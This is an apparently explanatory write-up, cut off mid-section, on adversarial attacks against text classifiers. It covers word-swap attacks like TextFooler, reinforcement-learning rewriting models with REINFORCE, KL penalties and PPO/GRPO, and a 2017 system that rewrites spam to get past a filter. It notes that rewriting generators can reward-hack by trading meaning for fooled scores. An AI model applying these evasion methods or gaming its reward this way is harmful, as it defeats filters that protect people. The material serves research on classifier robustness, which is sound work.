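# Sentence-level adversarial examples from a rewriting model trained by reinforcement learning

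## Word-level edits and sentence rewriting as ways to fool a classifier

Text classifiers are machine-learning models that sort writing into categories, such as spam or legitimate mail, positive or negative reviews, and real or fake news. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, even though the correct label has not changed. Researchers look for such inputs partly for security, since spammers write their mail to get past filters. They also use them to diagnose how classifiers fail. *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017) compares adversarial examples to the optical illusions that help researchers study human cognition.

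Most attacks on text classifiers change a sentence one word at a time. A smaller line of work, dating from 2017, trains a second model to rewrite the whole sentence, and word-level attacks are the standard such a model has to beat. The rewriting model is trained by reinforcement learning. It receives a numerical reward for each output, based on the classifier's scores, and shifts towards the kind of output that receives higher rewards.

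### One review, two answers

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) used their program TextFooler to attack a sentiment classifier. The classifier had correctly labeled this line from a film review as negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier then labeled the line positive.

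The classifier under attack is called the *victim model*, and it stays fixed while the attack changes the text. TextFooler cannot see the victim's parameters or gradients, but it can submit a text and get back the predicted label with a confidence score, say 95 percent negative. This is *score access*, a form of black-box access, and each submission is one *query*. Assuming score access is fairly realistic. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* that most models on Hugging Face, a public repository of pretrained models, report their confidence along with their prediction.

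The flip counts as an error only if the review is still negative. Under this condition, called *label preservation*, a person would give the new text the same correct label as the original. "Impossibly engineered circumstances" is odd English, and "engineered" is a milder criticism than "contrived", but a review that calls the characters "fully estranged from reality" is still negative, so this example meets the condition. Some other examples from the same program, TextFooler, don't meet it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes one in which TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake.

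Preserving a text's meaning and preserving its correct label are different requirements. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. The label can also stay the same when the meaning changes. "The characters are boring" makes a different complaint from the line about contrived situations but is just as negative.

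Attacks are usually measured by their *attack success rate*, the share of original texts for which the attack finds at least one version that passes its automatic checks and that the victim misclassifies. Researchers commonly start from texts that the victim classified correctly, so that its ordinary errors do not inflate the rate. If an attack succeeds on 80 of 100 such reviews, its success rate is 80 percent. Because the checks are automatic, the motorbike example also counts as a success.

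### Why the image recipe does not carry over

Much of the early work on adversarial examples concerned images, where a very simple recipe works. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method. Let x be the image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's parameters, and J the cost that training minimises, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of J with respect to x shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value increases the cost. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

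x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, this perturbation changed the answer of the image-recognition network GoogLeNet while the picture looked the same. Such a small step is enough because its effects add up across the pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output can shift by εmn. Because n is very large for an image, this shift can be large even though no single pixel changes noticeably.

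Changes to a sentence can't be hidden in this way. The review line has only twelve words, so a reader can see any change, and "contrived" can't be shifted 0.7 percent of the way towards another word. A single change can also reverse the meaning. Replacing "totally" with "never" turns the complaint about the characters into a defence of them. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives both reasons for abandoning the gradient method.

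Classifiers turn each word into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar contexts. An attacker who had the classifier's gradient could take a small step in that space and then pick the nearest actual word. Alzantot and colleagues object that this still assumes nobody will notice the replacement, and the nearest word is often the wrong one. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, that ordinary embedding spaces place "fast" close to "slow" and "east" close to "west". A correction known as *counter-fitting* pulls synonyms together and pushes such related words apart. It does not help with words that have several senses, since each word still gets only one point in the space.

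The last step is to try out replacements, but there are too many combinations to test them all. The review line has about eight content words, and if each had 50 possible replacements, the line would have some 46 trillion versions. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, prove that finding the best combination is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. Practical attacks therefore accept a combination that may not be the best, and many are greedy: they make the most damaging single change, keep it, and look for the next. Lei and colleagues also show that for two simplified kinds of neural classifier, the greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of the best achievable score. The proof requires diminishing returns, meaning that a replacement adds less the more replacements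 the text already has. This condition may not hold for large modern classifiers.

### How TextFooler searches

TextFooler first works out which words matter. It deletes each word in turn, queries the victim with what is left, and records how far the confidence in the correct label falls:

I(wᵢ) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without wᵢ)

Here X is the sentence, wᵢ is its i-th word, and F_Y is the victim's score for the correct label Y. Suppose the victim gives the review line a score of 0.95 for the correct label, negative. If deleting "contrived" lowers the score to 0.70, that word's importance is 0.25. If deleting "characters" lowers it only to 0.94, the importance is 0.01. When deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves the word further up the list. It then removes stop words such as "the" from the list, because replacing them tends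 to make the sentence ungrammatical.

TextFooler's word ranking takes queries, but it makes the attack much more effective. Jin and colleagues tested this on BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, by picking words at random while changing the same share of them. BERT's accuracy on film reviews under attack was 68.3 percent with random picks and 11.5 percent with the ranking.

TextFooler then takes the most important word and collects up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space, keeping only those with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means that two vectors point the same way). For "contrived", one of these is "engineered". The program discards candidates that are a different part of speech and puts each of the others into the sentence. It compares the old and new versions with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that turns a whole sentence into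 one vector, and discards versions that fall below a similarity threshold. Without this last check, TextFooler changed "very expressive", in a line about animated faces, to "very diction". With the check, it chose the adjective "affective" instead.

The victim then scores every remaining candidate. If any of them changes the victim's prediction, TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the victim's confidence most and moves to the next word in the ranking. The attack fails if it runs out of words before the prediction changes. The review line needed three replacements.

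A word-level attack has to repeat its search for every new text. Jin and colleagues' attack on BERT used an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words.

The filters also let some bad substitutions through. Jin and colleagues report examples in which "shows the ransom money" becomes "testify the ransom money" and "biking" becomes "motorcycle". In their pseudocode (though not in the prose beside it), the encoder compares each candidate with the sentence as it stands after any earlier replacements. Several small shifts in meaning could therefore add up to a large one, less visibly, without any single step failing the test.

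### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack, an open-source library that implements 16 published attacks, breaks every attack into the same four parts. The table compares TextFooler with the 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which uses a genetic algorithm.

| Part | What it determines | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal function | When the attack has succeeded | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
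| Transformation | Which changes are available | Swap a word for a neighbour in a counter-fitted space | The same |
| Constraints | Which altered texts are valid | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Word similarity, fit with the context according to a language model, share of words changed |
| Search method | In what order to try the changes | Greedy, most important word first | Keep a population of altered texts, recombine the better ones, mutate the results |

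The division is useful because a success rate depends on all the parts at once. Jin and colleagues reported a higher rate for TextFooler, which uses a greedy search, than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack, but TextFooler's advantage came from looser constraints. When Morris and colleagues reran both searches under identical constraints, the genetic one did better. An attack that accepts worse sentences will succeed more often, and this applies to a model that rewrites whole sentences at least as much as to one that swaps words.

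### What single-word edits leave out

Both attacks in the table use the same transformation, and it limits what any search can find. However cleverly the program picks its synonyms, the review line keeps its twelve positions and its order of clauses. A person who wanted to make the same complaint in other words has many more options:

- Reorder the clauses: "Cast in impossibly contrived situations, the characters are totally estranged from reality."
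- Change the voice: "The script casts its characters in impossibly contrived situations and estranges them totally from reality."
- Split the sentence: "The situations are impossibly contrived. The characters have lost all touch with reality." (Merging two sentences is the same move in reverse.)
- Cut it down: "Contrived plot, unreal characters."

Some word-level attacks allow more kinds of edits than TextFooler. The 2021 survey by Roth and colleagues lists insertion, deletion and reordering alongside replacement, and TextAttack includes CLARE, which can insert words and merge neighbouring ones. Such edits can change a sentence's length a little, and in principle enough insertions and deletions can turn any sentence into any other.

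However, to move "the characters" behind the opening clause one word at a time, a search has to pass through something like "Cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality", which a grammar constraint would reject. Even without that constraint, a greedy search would take this route only if the victim model's confidence happened to fall at each step. In practice, according to the survey, such attacks leave the rough syntactic structure of the text unchanged.

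Classifiers are sensitive to sentence structure. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a sentiment classifier correctly labeled "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as negative but mislabeled "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The second version only swaps the clauses and changes "a" to "the".

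Their system takes a sentence and a template for the grammatical form of the output, and writes a paraphrase to fit. With this extra freedom, it can lose part of the original meaning. Given a review that began "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style", the system produced one that began "so he's filmed in a natural, unforced style". The paraphrase has a new structure but drops "moody" and "heartbreaking", which carried much of the verdict.

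### Text in, adversarial text out

The paraphraser is a *sequence-to-sequence* (seq2seq) model, a design best known from machine translation. In the version of Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, one neural network reads the input word by word and compresses it into a vector v. A second network writes the output, also word by word. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given v and the words it has written so far. The probability of a whole output y₁ … y_T′ for an input x₁ … x_T is the product of these steps:

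p(y₁, …, y_T′ | x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | v, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The network stops writing when it produces a special end-of-sentence symbol, so the output length T′ can differ from the input length T. The third word of the output also need not correspond to the third word of the input. Such a model could therefore produce any of the four rewrites of the review line. Later designs let the writing network use the individual input words instead of relying on the one vector, but they allow the same flexibility in length and wording.

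An attack can use a model of this kind as its *generator*, which turns the original text into an adversarial one. In Wong's early statement of the task, the generator is given a text x with a known label and must write an x′ that the fixed victim labels incorrectly but a person would still label correctly. The second condition is easy to overlook. If x is a negative review, rewriting it as "The characters are wonderfully true to life" would probably get a "positive" from the victim, but the attack would have failed because that label is correct for the new text.

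Roth and colleagues (2024) see speed as part of the appeal of a trained generator, which needs no search for each new text and can produce a rewrite in milliseconds. It can also produce several different rewrites of the same original. But they acknowledge that such models are hard to train and can easily produce text that is ungrammatical, irrelevant or repetitive.

Training a rewriting model poses a more basic problem, which is the lack of correct answers to learn from. Sutskever and colleagues trained their translation model on 12 million sentence pairs, raising the probability of the right French sentence for each English one. An attacker has no such pairs. Each would have to match a negative sentence with a rewrite that a person still reads as negative but the victim classifier scores as positive. Nobody can write down such rewrites without querying that classifier, and a different classifier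 would need a different set.

Iyyer and colleagues trained their system on millions of ordinary paraphrases, made by translating Czech sentences into English and pairing the results with existing English versions. They then generated paraphrases from ten templates and checked whether any fooled the classifier. The system received no feedback from the classifier during training, and they suggested adding such feedback in future work.

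The generator has to learn from one number, the victim's confidence that the review is negative, which it gets back each time it submits a version of the review line. It cannot learn from a gradient, because score access does not provide one. Even an attacker with full access could not simply pass the victim's error back into the generator, because the error would have to pass through a choice between discrete words.

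## How a victim model's scores train a rewriting model

Neural networks normally learn by *backpropagation*. The training program measures the error at the output, then works backwards through the network with the chain rule of calculus to find how much each parameter contributed. It then moves each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. This works only if every step between the parameters and the error is smooth, so that a tiny change in a parameter produces a tiny change in the result.

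When a generator feeds its text to a victim model, the victim's score does not change smoothly with the generator's parameters, because the generator chooses each word by random sampling. Suppose the generator assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "contrived" and 0.4 to "artificial" for the next word. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "contrived" if the number is below 0.6. The victim receives only the word. If training raises the 0.6 to 0.601, almost every random number still produces the same word, and the score stays the same. For the few numbers between 0.6 and 0.601, the word changes and the score jumps. The derivative of the score is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it can't guide changes to the parameters.

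Backpropagation can pass an error through some random steps. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a draw from a normal distribution. The draw can be written as μ + σz, where z is random noise, so it shifts smoothly with the mean μ. He found no such general relationship for a unit that outputs either 0 or 1, and choosing a word is the same kind of step with thousands of options.

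*RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) describes two common ways around the problem. The first replaces the draw with a smooth approximation, but the attacker would still need the victim's gradient. The second treats the generator as a *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and needs only the score from the victim.

### The REINFORCE gradient

The score of a single sampled rewrite jumps, but the average score over all possible rewrites changes smoothly with their probabilities. Let x be the original text, y a rewrite, and p_θ(y | x) the probability that a generator with parameters θ writes y. Let r(y) be the reward, for example the fall in the victim's confidence in the correct label. The expected reward is

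J(θ) = Σ_y p_θ(y | x) r(y)

The parameters affect only the probabilities. The reward for a given text is a fixed number, because the victim does not change. The gradient is therefore

∇J = Σ_y r(y) ∇p_θ(y | x)

This sum runs over every text the generator could write, far too many to submit to the victim. If each term contained the factor p_θ(y | x), the sum would be an average, and a few random samples would be enough to estimate it. The *log-derivative trick* supplies that factor. The derivative of log p is ∇p / p, so ∇p = p ∇log p, and substituting this gives

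∇J = Σ_y p_θ(y | x) r(y) ∇log p_θ(y | x) = E[r(y) ∇log p_θ(y | x)]

where E is the average over rewrites sampled from the generator. The attacker samples a rewrite, queries the victim, and multiplies the resulting reward by ∇log p_θ(y | x). Ordinary backpropagation through the generator alone yields this last term, so no error has to pass through the victim or the choice of words.

The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, and supervised training raises it for a correct translation. REINFORCE does the same with the generator's own samples. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, describe it as treating the samples as correct answers and weighting them by their rewards. Williams, who named the method, proved that its updates follow the gradient of the expected reward on average, though any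 single update can point in quite a different direction.

### An example with three rewrites

Suppose the generator can write only three versions of the review line about contrived situations. The victim model classifies the original as negative with 0.95 confidence, and the reward for each version is how much it lowers that confidence. The numbers are invented.

| Rewrite | Probability | Victim's confidence in "negative" | Reward |
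|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Cast in impossibly contrived situations, the characters are totally estranged from reality." | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B: "The situations are impossibly contrived. The characters have lost all touch with reality." | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| C: "Contrived plot, unreal characters." | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0 |

Only B fools the victim. The mean reward is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.155.

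The network does not store probabilities directly. It computes a number called a *logit* for each option, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For a softmax, the derivative of log p of the sampled option with respect to logit i is 1 − pᵢ if i is that option and −pᵢ if it is not. Averaging over the samples gives a simple result, where r̄ is the mean reward:

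∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

- A: 0.7 × (0.05 − 0.155) = −0.0735
- B: 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.155) = 0.089
- C: 0.1 × (0 − 0.155) = −0.0155

The logit of B rises and the other two fall. A's logit falls even though its reward is positive, because that reward is below average. After one step of size 1, B's probability is 0.23 and the mean reward is 0.169.

### Baselines

These are averages, but a real generator learns from individual samples. It samples A seven times out of ten. With a reward of 0.05, a sample of A changes the three logits by +0.015, −0.010 and −0.005, which wrongly makes A more likely. The occasional sample of B corrects this with much larger changes of −0.42, +0.48 and −0.06. The average update goes in the right direction, but a run of unlucky samples can make A so probable that the generator hardly ever samples B. Williams notes that a simple two-action version of the algorithm always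 has some chance of settling permanently on the worse action.

The usual remedy is to subtract a reference value b, the *baseline*, from the reward, so that the update is (r(y) − b) ∇log p_θ(y | x). As Rennie and colleagues show in a short proof, this does not change the average as long as b does not depend on the sampled text:

E[b ∇log p_θ(y | x)] = b Σ_y ∇p_θ(y | x) = b ∇ Σ_y p_θ(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

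The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline b must not depend on the sampled text. In the extreme case where b is that text's own reward, every update is zero and the generator learns nothing.

With the mean reward of 0.155 as the baseline, sampling A now lowers its logit by 0.0315. The expected gradients are still −0.0735, 0.089 and −0.0155, but the total variance of the single-sample updates falls from about 0.069 to 0.036.

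The theory does not determine which baseline is best, but Williams reports that one that follows recent rewards can make learning much faster. A baseline can also depend on the original text, which is useful for an attack because some reviews are much easier to flip than others. With one baseline for all reviews, a mediocre rewrite of an easy review would score above it, while the best available rewrite of a hard review would score below it. Roth and colleagues therefore keep a separate average for each original.

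### The KL penalty

Without any restraint, the generator in the example would end up writing only B. One successful rewrite per review is enough for an attack, but a real generator can write anything, so it could end up repeating a stock phrase that makes the victim score any review as positive. Producing nearly the same output whatever the input is called *mode collapse*.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had a setup close to an attack. They trained a language model to continue excerpts from books, using a sentiment classifier's score for "positive" as the reward. Maximising that score without constraints, they write, would lead to incoherent text. They therefore subtracted a penalty based on the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p₀ is the starting model,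 the new objective is

E[r(y)] − β KL(p_θ ‖ p₀), with KL(p_θ ‖ p₀) = E[log (p_θ(y | x) / p₀(y | x))]

The effective reward for each rewrite y is r(y) − β log (p_θ(y | x) / p₀(y | x)), where the second term is a penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the rewrite's probability rises above its starting value.

The optimum has a simple formula. If one text earned more after the penalty than another, shifting some probability towards it would improve the total. At the best distribution, every text must therefore earn the same amount. Setting r(y) − β log (p*(y) / p₀(y)) equal to a constant and solving gives

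p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the starting model as a prior belief and the exponential term as evidence that updates it.

For the three rewrites and β = 0.2, the products are 0.7 × e^0.25 = 0.90, 0.2 × e³ = 4.02 and 0.1 × e⁰ = 0.10. Dividing by their sum, 5.02, gives about 0.18, 0.80 and 0.02. The table also shows the results for a larger and a smaller β.

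| β | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.155 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.00006 | 0.99994 | 0.000003 | 0.60 | 1.61 |

With a large weight, the generator barely changes and seldom fools the victim, while with a small weight it gets nearly all the available reward but writes only the kind of text that earns it. Ziegler and colleagues measured the same trade-off in their experiment. As the model moved further from its starting point, its reward rose and its text became less natural.

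The penalty is much larger for stock phrases than for B. Suppose the starting model gives some stock phrase a probability of one in a billion as a paraphrase of the review. Writing it every time would incur a penalty of 0.2 × ln(10⁹), about 4.1, while the fall in confidence can add at most 1 to the reward. The penalty for always writing B is only 0.2 × ln 5, about 0.32. The KL divergence in this direction penalises text that is improbable under the starting model but hardly penalises dropping alternatives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this "mode seeking".

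Researchers disagree about how well the penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every option that starts with a non-zero probability still has one at the optimum, and concludes that the generator cannot collapse. In the table, though, C's probability at β = 0.05 is three in a million, which is effectively zero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the expected-reward objective itself. The penalty only opposes this pressure, so its weight needs careful tuning.

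Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, adds that a real network may be unable to represent the optimum. He considers rewards of 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. In a toy problem with nine valid sequences, he used a model too simple to spread its probability properly over all nine. After training, the model put 97 percent of its probability on three of them at β = 0.2, and on one at β = 0.1.

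Dymetman also shows that the effect of a given β depends on how often the starting model succeeds. To reach 90 percent valid outputs, β has to be about 0.23 if the starting model succeeds 10 percent of the time, but 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Ziegler and colleagues found that even with the same starting model and β, runs with different random seeds could drift from that model by quite different amounts. In some experiments they therefore set a target for the divergence and adjusted β during training to meet it.

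Dymetman notes that some recent work on mathematical reasoning drops the penalty. In that work, a program can check whether the final answer is right, however oddly the model reasons. A rewriting attack has no such check on whether a rewrite preserves the original meaning, so there is more reason to keep the penalty.

### Putting meaning into the reward

The KL penalty favours texts that have a high probability under the starting model, but these texts do not always preserve the correct label. A paraphrase model sometimes softens or omits a criticism, and such a rewrite may incur only a small penalty. If the victim then assigns a lower probability to the negative label, the generator receives a reward for changing the review's verdict. Attackers therefore use two main ways to make the reward also depend on how well the rewrite preserves the original meaning.

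The reward can be a *weighted sum* of a score for fooling the victim and a score for preserving meaning. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, give each a weight of 0.5. Their meaning score comes from a natural language inference (NLI) model, which predicts whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. They average its entailment scores from original to rewrite and from rewrite to original.

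A *pass-or-fail gate* rewards the rewriting model for fooling the victim only if the text passes every check, and otherwise sets the reward to zero. Roth and colleagues use such a gate.

The two can rank the same texts differently. In this invented example, the score for fooling the victim model is 1 minus that model's confidence in the correct label, and the gate requires a meaning score of at least 0.5.

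| Text | Victim's confidence in correct label | Meaning score | Equal weights | Fooling weighted 2 to 1 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, does not fool the victim | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.333 | 0.05 |
| Faithful, fools the victim | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.675 | 0.633 | 0.55 |
| Meaningless, fools the victim | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.515 | 0.670 | 0 |

With equal weights, the meaningless text scores higher than the faithful rewrite that fails to fool the victim. If no faithful rewrite of a review fools the victim, or the generator hasn't found one yet, training would push the generator towards nonsense. When fooling counts twice as much as meaning, the meaningless text also scores higher than the faithful rewrite that succeeds. This is *reward hacking*, earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep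 Reinforced Model* (Vijayaraghavan and Roy, 2019) uses this 2-to-1 ratio for its fooling and meaning scores, though it also adds a smaller term for similar spelling.

The gate prevents this trade of meaning for confidence, but it gives the generator less to learn from. If every sampled rewrite of a review fails the checks, all the rewards are zero, regardless of how close each rewrite came to passing. A weighted sum would still give the better attempts higher rewards. The gate also gives no extra reward for exceeding its threshold, so a rewrite that scores 0.51 for meaning and fools the victim slightly better earns a higher reward than one that scores 0.95.

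A gate with a KL penalty does not eliminate failing texts either. A text with a reward of zero still has probability p₀(y)/Z, which was 2 percent for C in the earlier example, so the attacker has to run the checks again on whatever the trained generator writes. Both designs also depend on the automatic measure of meaning, and a generator trained against it can learn to exploit that measure's errors just as it exploits the victim's.

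### Self-critical training, PPO, RLOO and GRPO

The attacks in the following sections use several variants of this method, which differ mainly in how the baseline is chosen and how much one batch of samples can change the generator.

**Self-critical training** uses the reward of the generator's *greedy* output as the baseline. The generator writes this output by taking the most probable word at each step, and the update uses the random sample's reward minus the greedy output's reward. If the greedy output in the example is A, sampling B gives 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, sampling C gives −0.05, and sampling A changes nothing. The greedy output does not depend on the random sample, so the gradient stays unbiased. Each original requires writing and scoring a second text. Rennie and colleagues developed the method for image captions, where it raised the best result on a standard measure of caption quality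 from 104.9 to 114.7.

**Proximal policy optimization (PPO)** makes several updates from the same batch of samples while limiting how far they can change the generator. After the first update, the samples come from a slightly outdated generator, so PPO corrects for this with ρ, the ratio of a text's new probability to its old one. It then maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where A is the *advantage* (the reward minus the baseline) and clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising a good text's probability by more than 20 percent adds nothing to the objective, so B's probability could rise from 0.2 to 0.24 before the incentive stops. Lowering a bad text's probability below 80 percent of its old value likewise adds nothing. Hu and colleagues and Kassem and Saad both print a formula that takes the smaller of ρ and its clipped value before multiplying by A.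 This is equivalent for good texts but removes the limit on how far the probability of bad ones can fall. PPO commonly gets its baseline from a *critic*, a second network trained to predict the reward, but Hu and colleagues instead normalise the rewards across the stored samples.

**REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO)** saves memory because it needs no critic (*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). The generator writes k rewrites of the same original, and the baseline for each is the mean reward of the other k − 1. Suppose it writes A (reward 0.05) twice, B (0.6) once and C (0) once. The baseline for B is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3 = 0.033, so its advantage is 0.567. Each A gets −0.167 and C gets −0.233. The estimate is unbiased because each sample's baseline is independent of its own reward. *Back to Basics* (2024) credits the estimator to a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues and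 applies it to language models.

**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** also compares several rewrites of one original, but it subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses PPO's clipping. For the same four samples, B's advantage is (0.6 − 0.175)/0.246, or about 1.7. Including a sample's own reward in the mean only scales the leave-one-out advantage by (k − 1)/k. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If four rewrites of a hard review earn nearly identical rewards, the division makes their advantages as large as those in a group with widely spread rewards, even if the differences are just noise in the victim's scores.

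### One reward for a whole sentence

The victim scores a finished text, so the generator gets one number for a dozen or more word choices. Working out how much each choice contributed to the score is the *credit assignment* problem. Perhaps B fools the victim only because of "lost all touch", but the update applies the same advantage to every word, including "The". RLOO does not change this. In the implementation that *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) describes, one advantage multiplies the summed log-probabilities of all the words in a sample.

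The method still works on average. The word "the" appears in both successful and unsuccessful rewrites, so the increases and decreases in its probability tend to cancel out, while a phrase that lowers the victim's confidence becomes more likely over time. But this takes many samples. Williams found that REINFORCE was especially slow when the only reward came at the end of an episode, and attributed this to spreading credit or blame uniformly over all the earlier steps. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million sampled texts in each run, and in an attack each of those would be a query to the victim model.

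TextFooler's word-by-word deletions avoid this problem. A rewriting model could do something similar by keeping the sampled words up to a given point and completing the sentence greedily, which gives each word its own baseline. Rennie and colleagues tried this on image captions and saw no significant further gain, and in an attack every such completion would need another query. Kassem and Saad apply the KL penalty to each word separately, so the generator gets precise feedback about where it departed from ordinary paraphrasing, but not about which departure fooled the victim.

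*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) assigns credit more finely by weighting each word according to how far the words after it drift from the reference model. Its experiments are on mathematical reasoning, not attacks.

### Why training starts from a paraphrase model

REINFORCE learns only from texts that the generator writes. A generator with random parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words could write 10⁴⁸ different twelve-word texts, and practically none of them would be an English sentence, let alone a paraphrase of the review. A gate would therefore set every reward to zero, and without a gate the generator would learn from whatever nonsense the victim misclassified.

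Researchers therefore begin with supervised training. Rennie and colleagues first trained their captioning model on captions written by people. The equivalent for an attack is training on ordinary paraphrase pairs. Vijayaraghavan and Roy say such pretraining helps ease the "cold-start issue" but does not guarantee that the resulting texts fool the victim. The paraphrase model usually also serves as p₀, the fixed reference for the KL penalty.

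The choice of starting model also limits which rewrites the attack can find. At β = 0.2, a reward of 0.6 raises a text's probability by a factor of e³, about 20, relative to a text with no reward. This was enough to make B the most likely output because the starting model already wrote it one time in five. An equally successful rewrite with a starting probability of one in a million would end up with a probability of at most one in 50,000, and training would probably never sample it.

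## DANCin SEQ2SEQ against a spam filter

In 2017, Wong, a computer scientist at Stanford, trained a seq2seq model to rewrite spam so that a filter would accept it as legitimate mail. DANCin SEQ2SEQ (Dueling Adversarial Neural Classification in SEQ2SEQ models) was the first attack of this kind, but its rewrites rarely got past the filter, and every training run ended in mode collapse. Wong's explanation for the collapse only partly fits the system, and a question-rewriting model that Google researchers trained the same year suggests a different explanation.

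### A chatbot method turned into an attack

Wong took the training method from chatbot research. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, wanted a seq2seq model to write replies that nobody could tell from human ones. They trained it alongside a second network, the *discriminator*, which estimated the probability that a reply came from a person. The seq2seq model received that probability as its reward. The discriminator kept training on new human and machine replies, so it improved along with the seq2seq model.

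Two networks that compete in this way form a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a design that had worked well for images. "Adversarial" here refers to the competition between the networks, not to adversarial examples. Li and colleagues used REINFORCE to get around the discrete choice of words and called their version *adversarial REINFORCE*.

Wong replaced the discriminator with a spam filter and used the probability the filter assigned to the wrong label as the reward. Unlike the discriminator, the filter stayed fixed during training.

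### The filter, the generator and the judge

The messages came from the Enron-Spam dataset, which has 16,545 legitimate emails ("ham") and 17,171 spam emails. To reduce the computation needed for training, Wong cut or padded each message to 30 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The vocabulary was the 3,000 most frequent tokens in each class, 4,628 in total because the two lists overlap. A placeholder replaced any token outside this vocabulary.

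The victim was a Naive Bayes filter, which experts had told Wong was the most common type in practice. It classified 96.0 percent of the validation messages correctly. A filter of this type ignores word order and adds up one weight per word:

log odds of spam = log (P(spam) / P(ham)) + Σ log (P(word | spam) / P(word | ham))

Words more common in spam have positive weights, and words more common in ham have negative ones. This makes the filter easy to mislead. Lowd and Meek showed in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) that enough words typical of legitimate mail can outweigh the rest of a spam message.

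The generator started as an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its input. It used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time. Wong trained the autoencoder on the spam and ham messages for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. One copy then became the generator, which was changed further by reinforcement learning, while another stayed fixed as an "impartial judge" of similarity. The judge turns the original x and the rewrite x′ into vectors and compares them by cosine similarity. Wong reasoned that a network that had never learned to separate spam from ham would measure similarity less narrowly.

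The reward was a weighted sum:

r(x′) = λ_adv · Q_ham(x′) + λ_sim · cos(Judge(x), Judge(x′))

Q_ham is the filter's probability that the rewrite is legitimate. The two weights add up to 1, and Wong tried 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 for λ_adv, the weight on fooling the filter. The baseline was a running average of the rewards for all messages.

### Higher scores, but still spam

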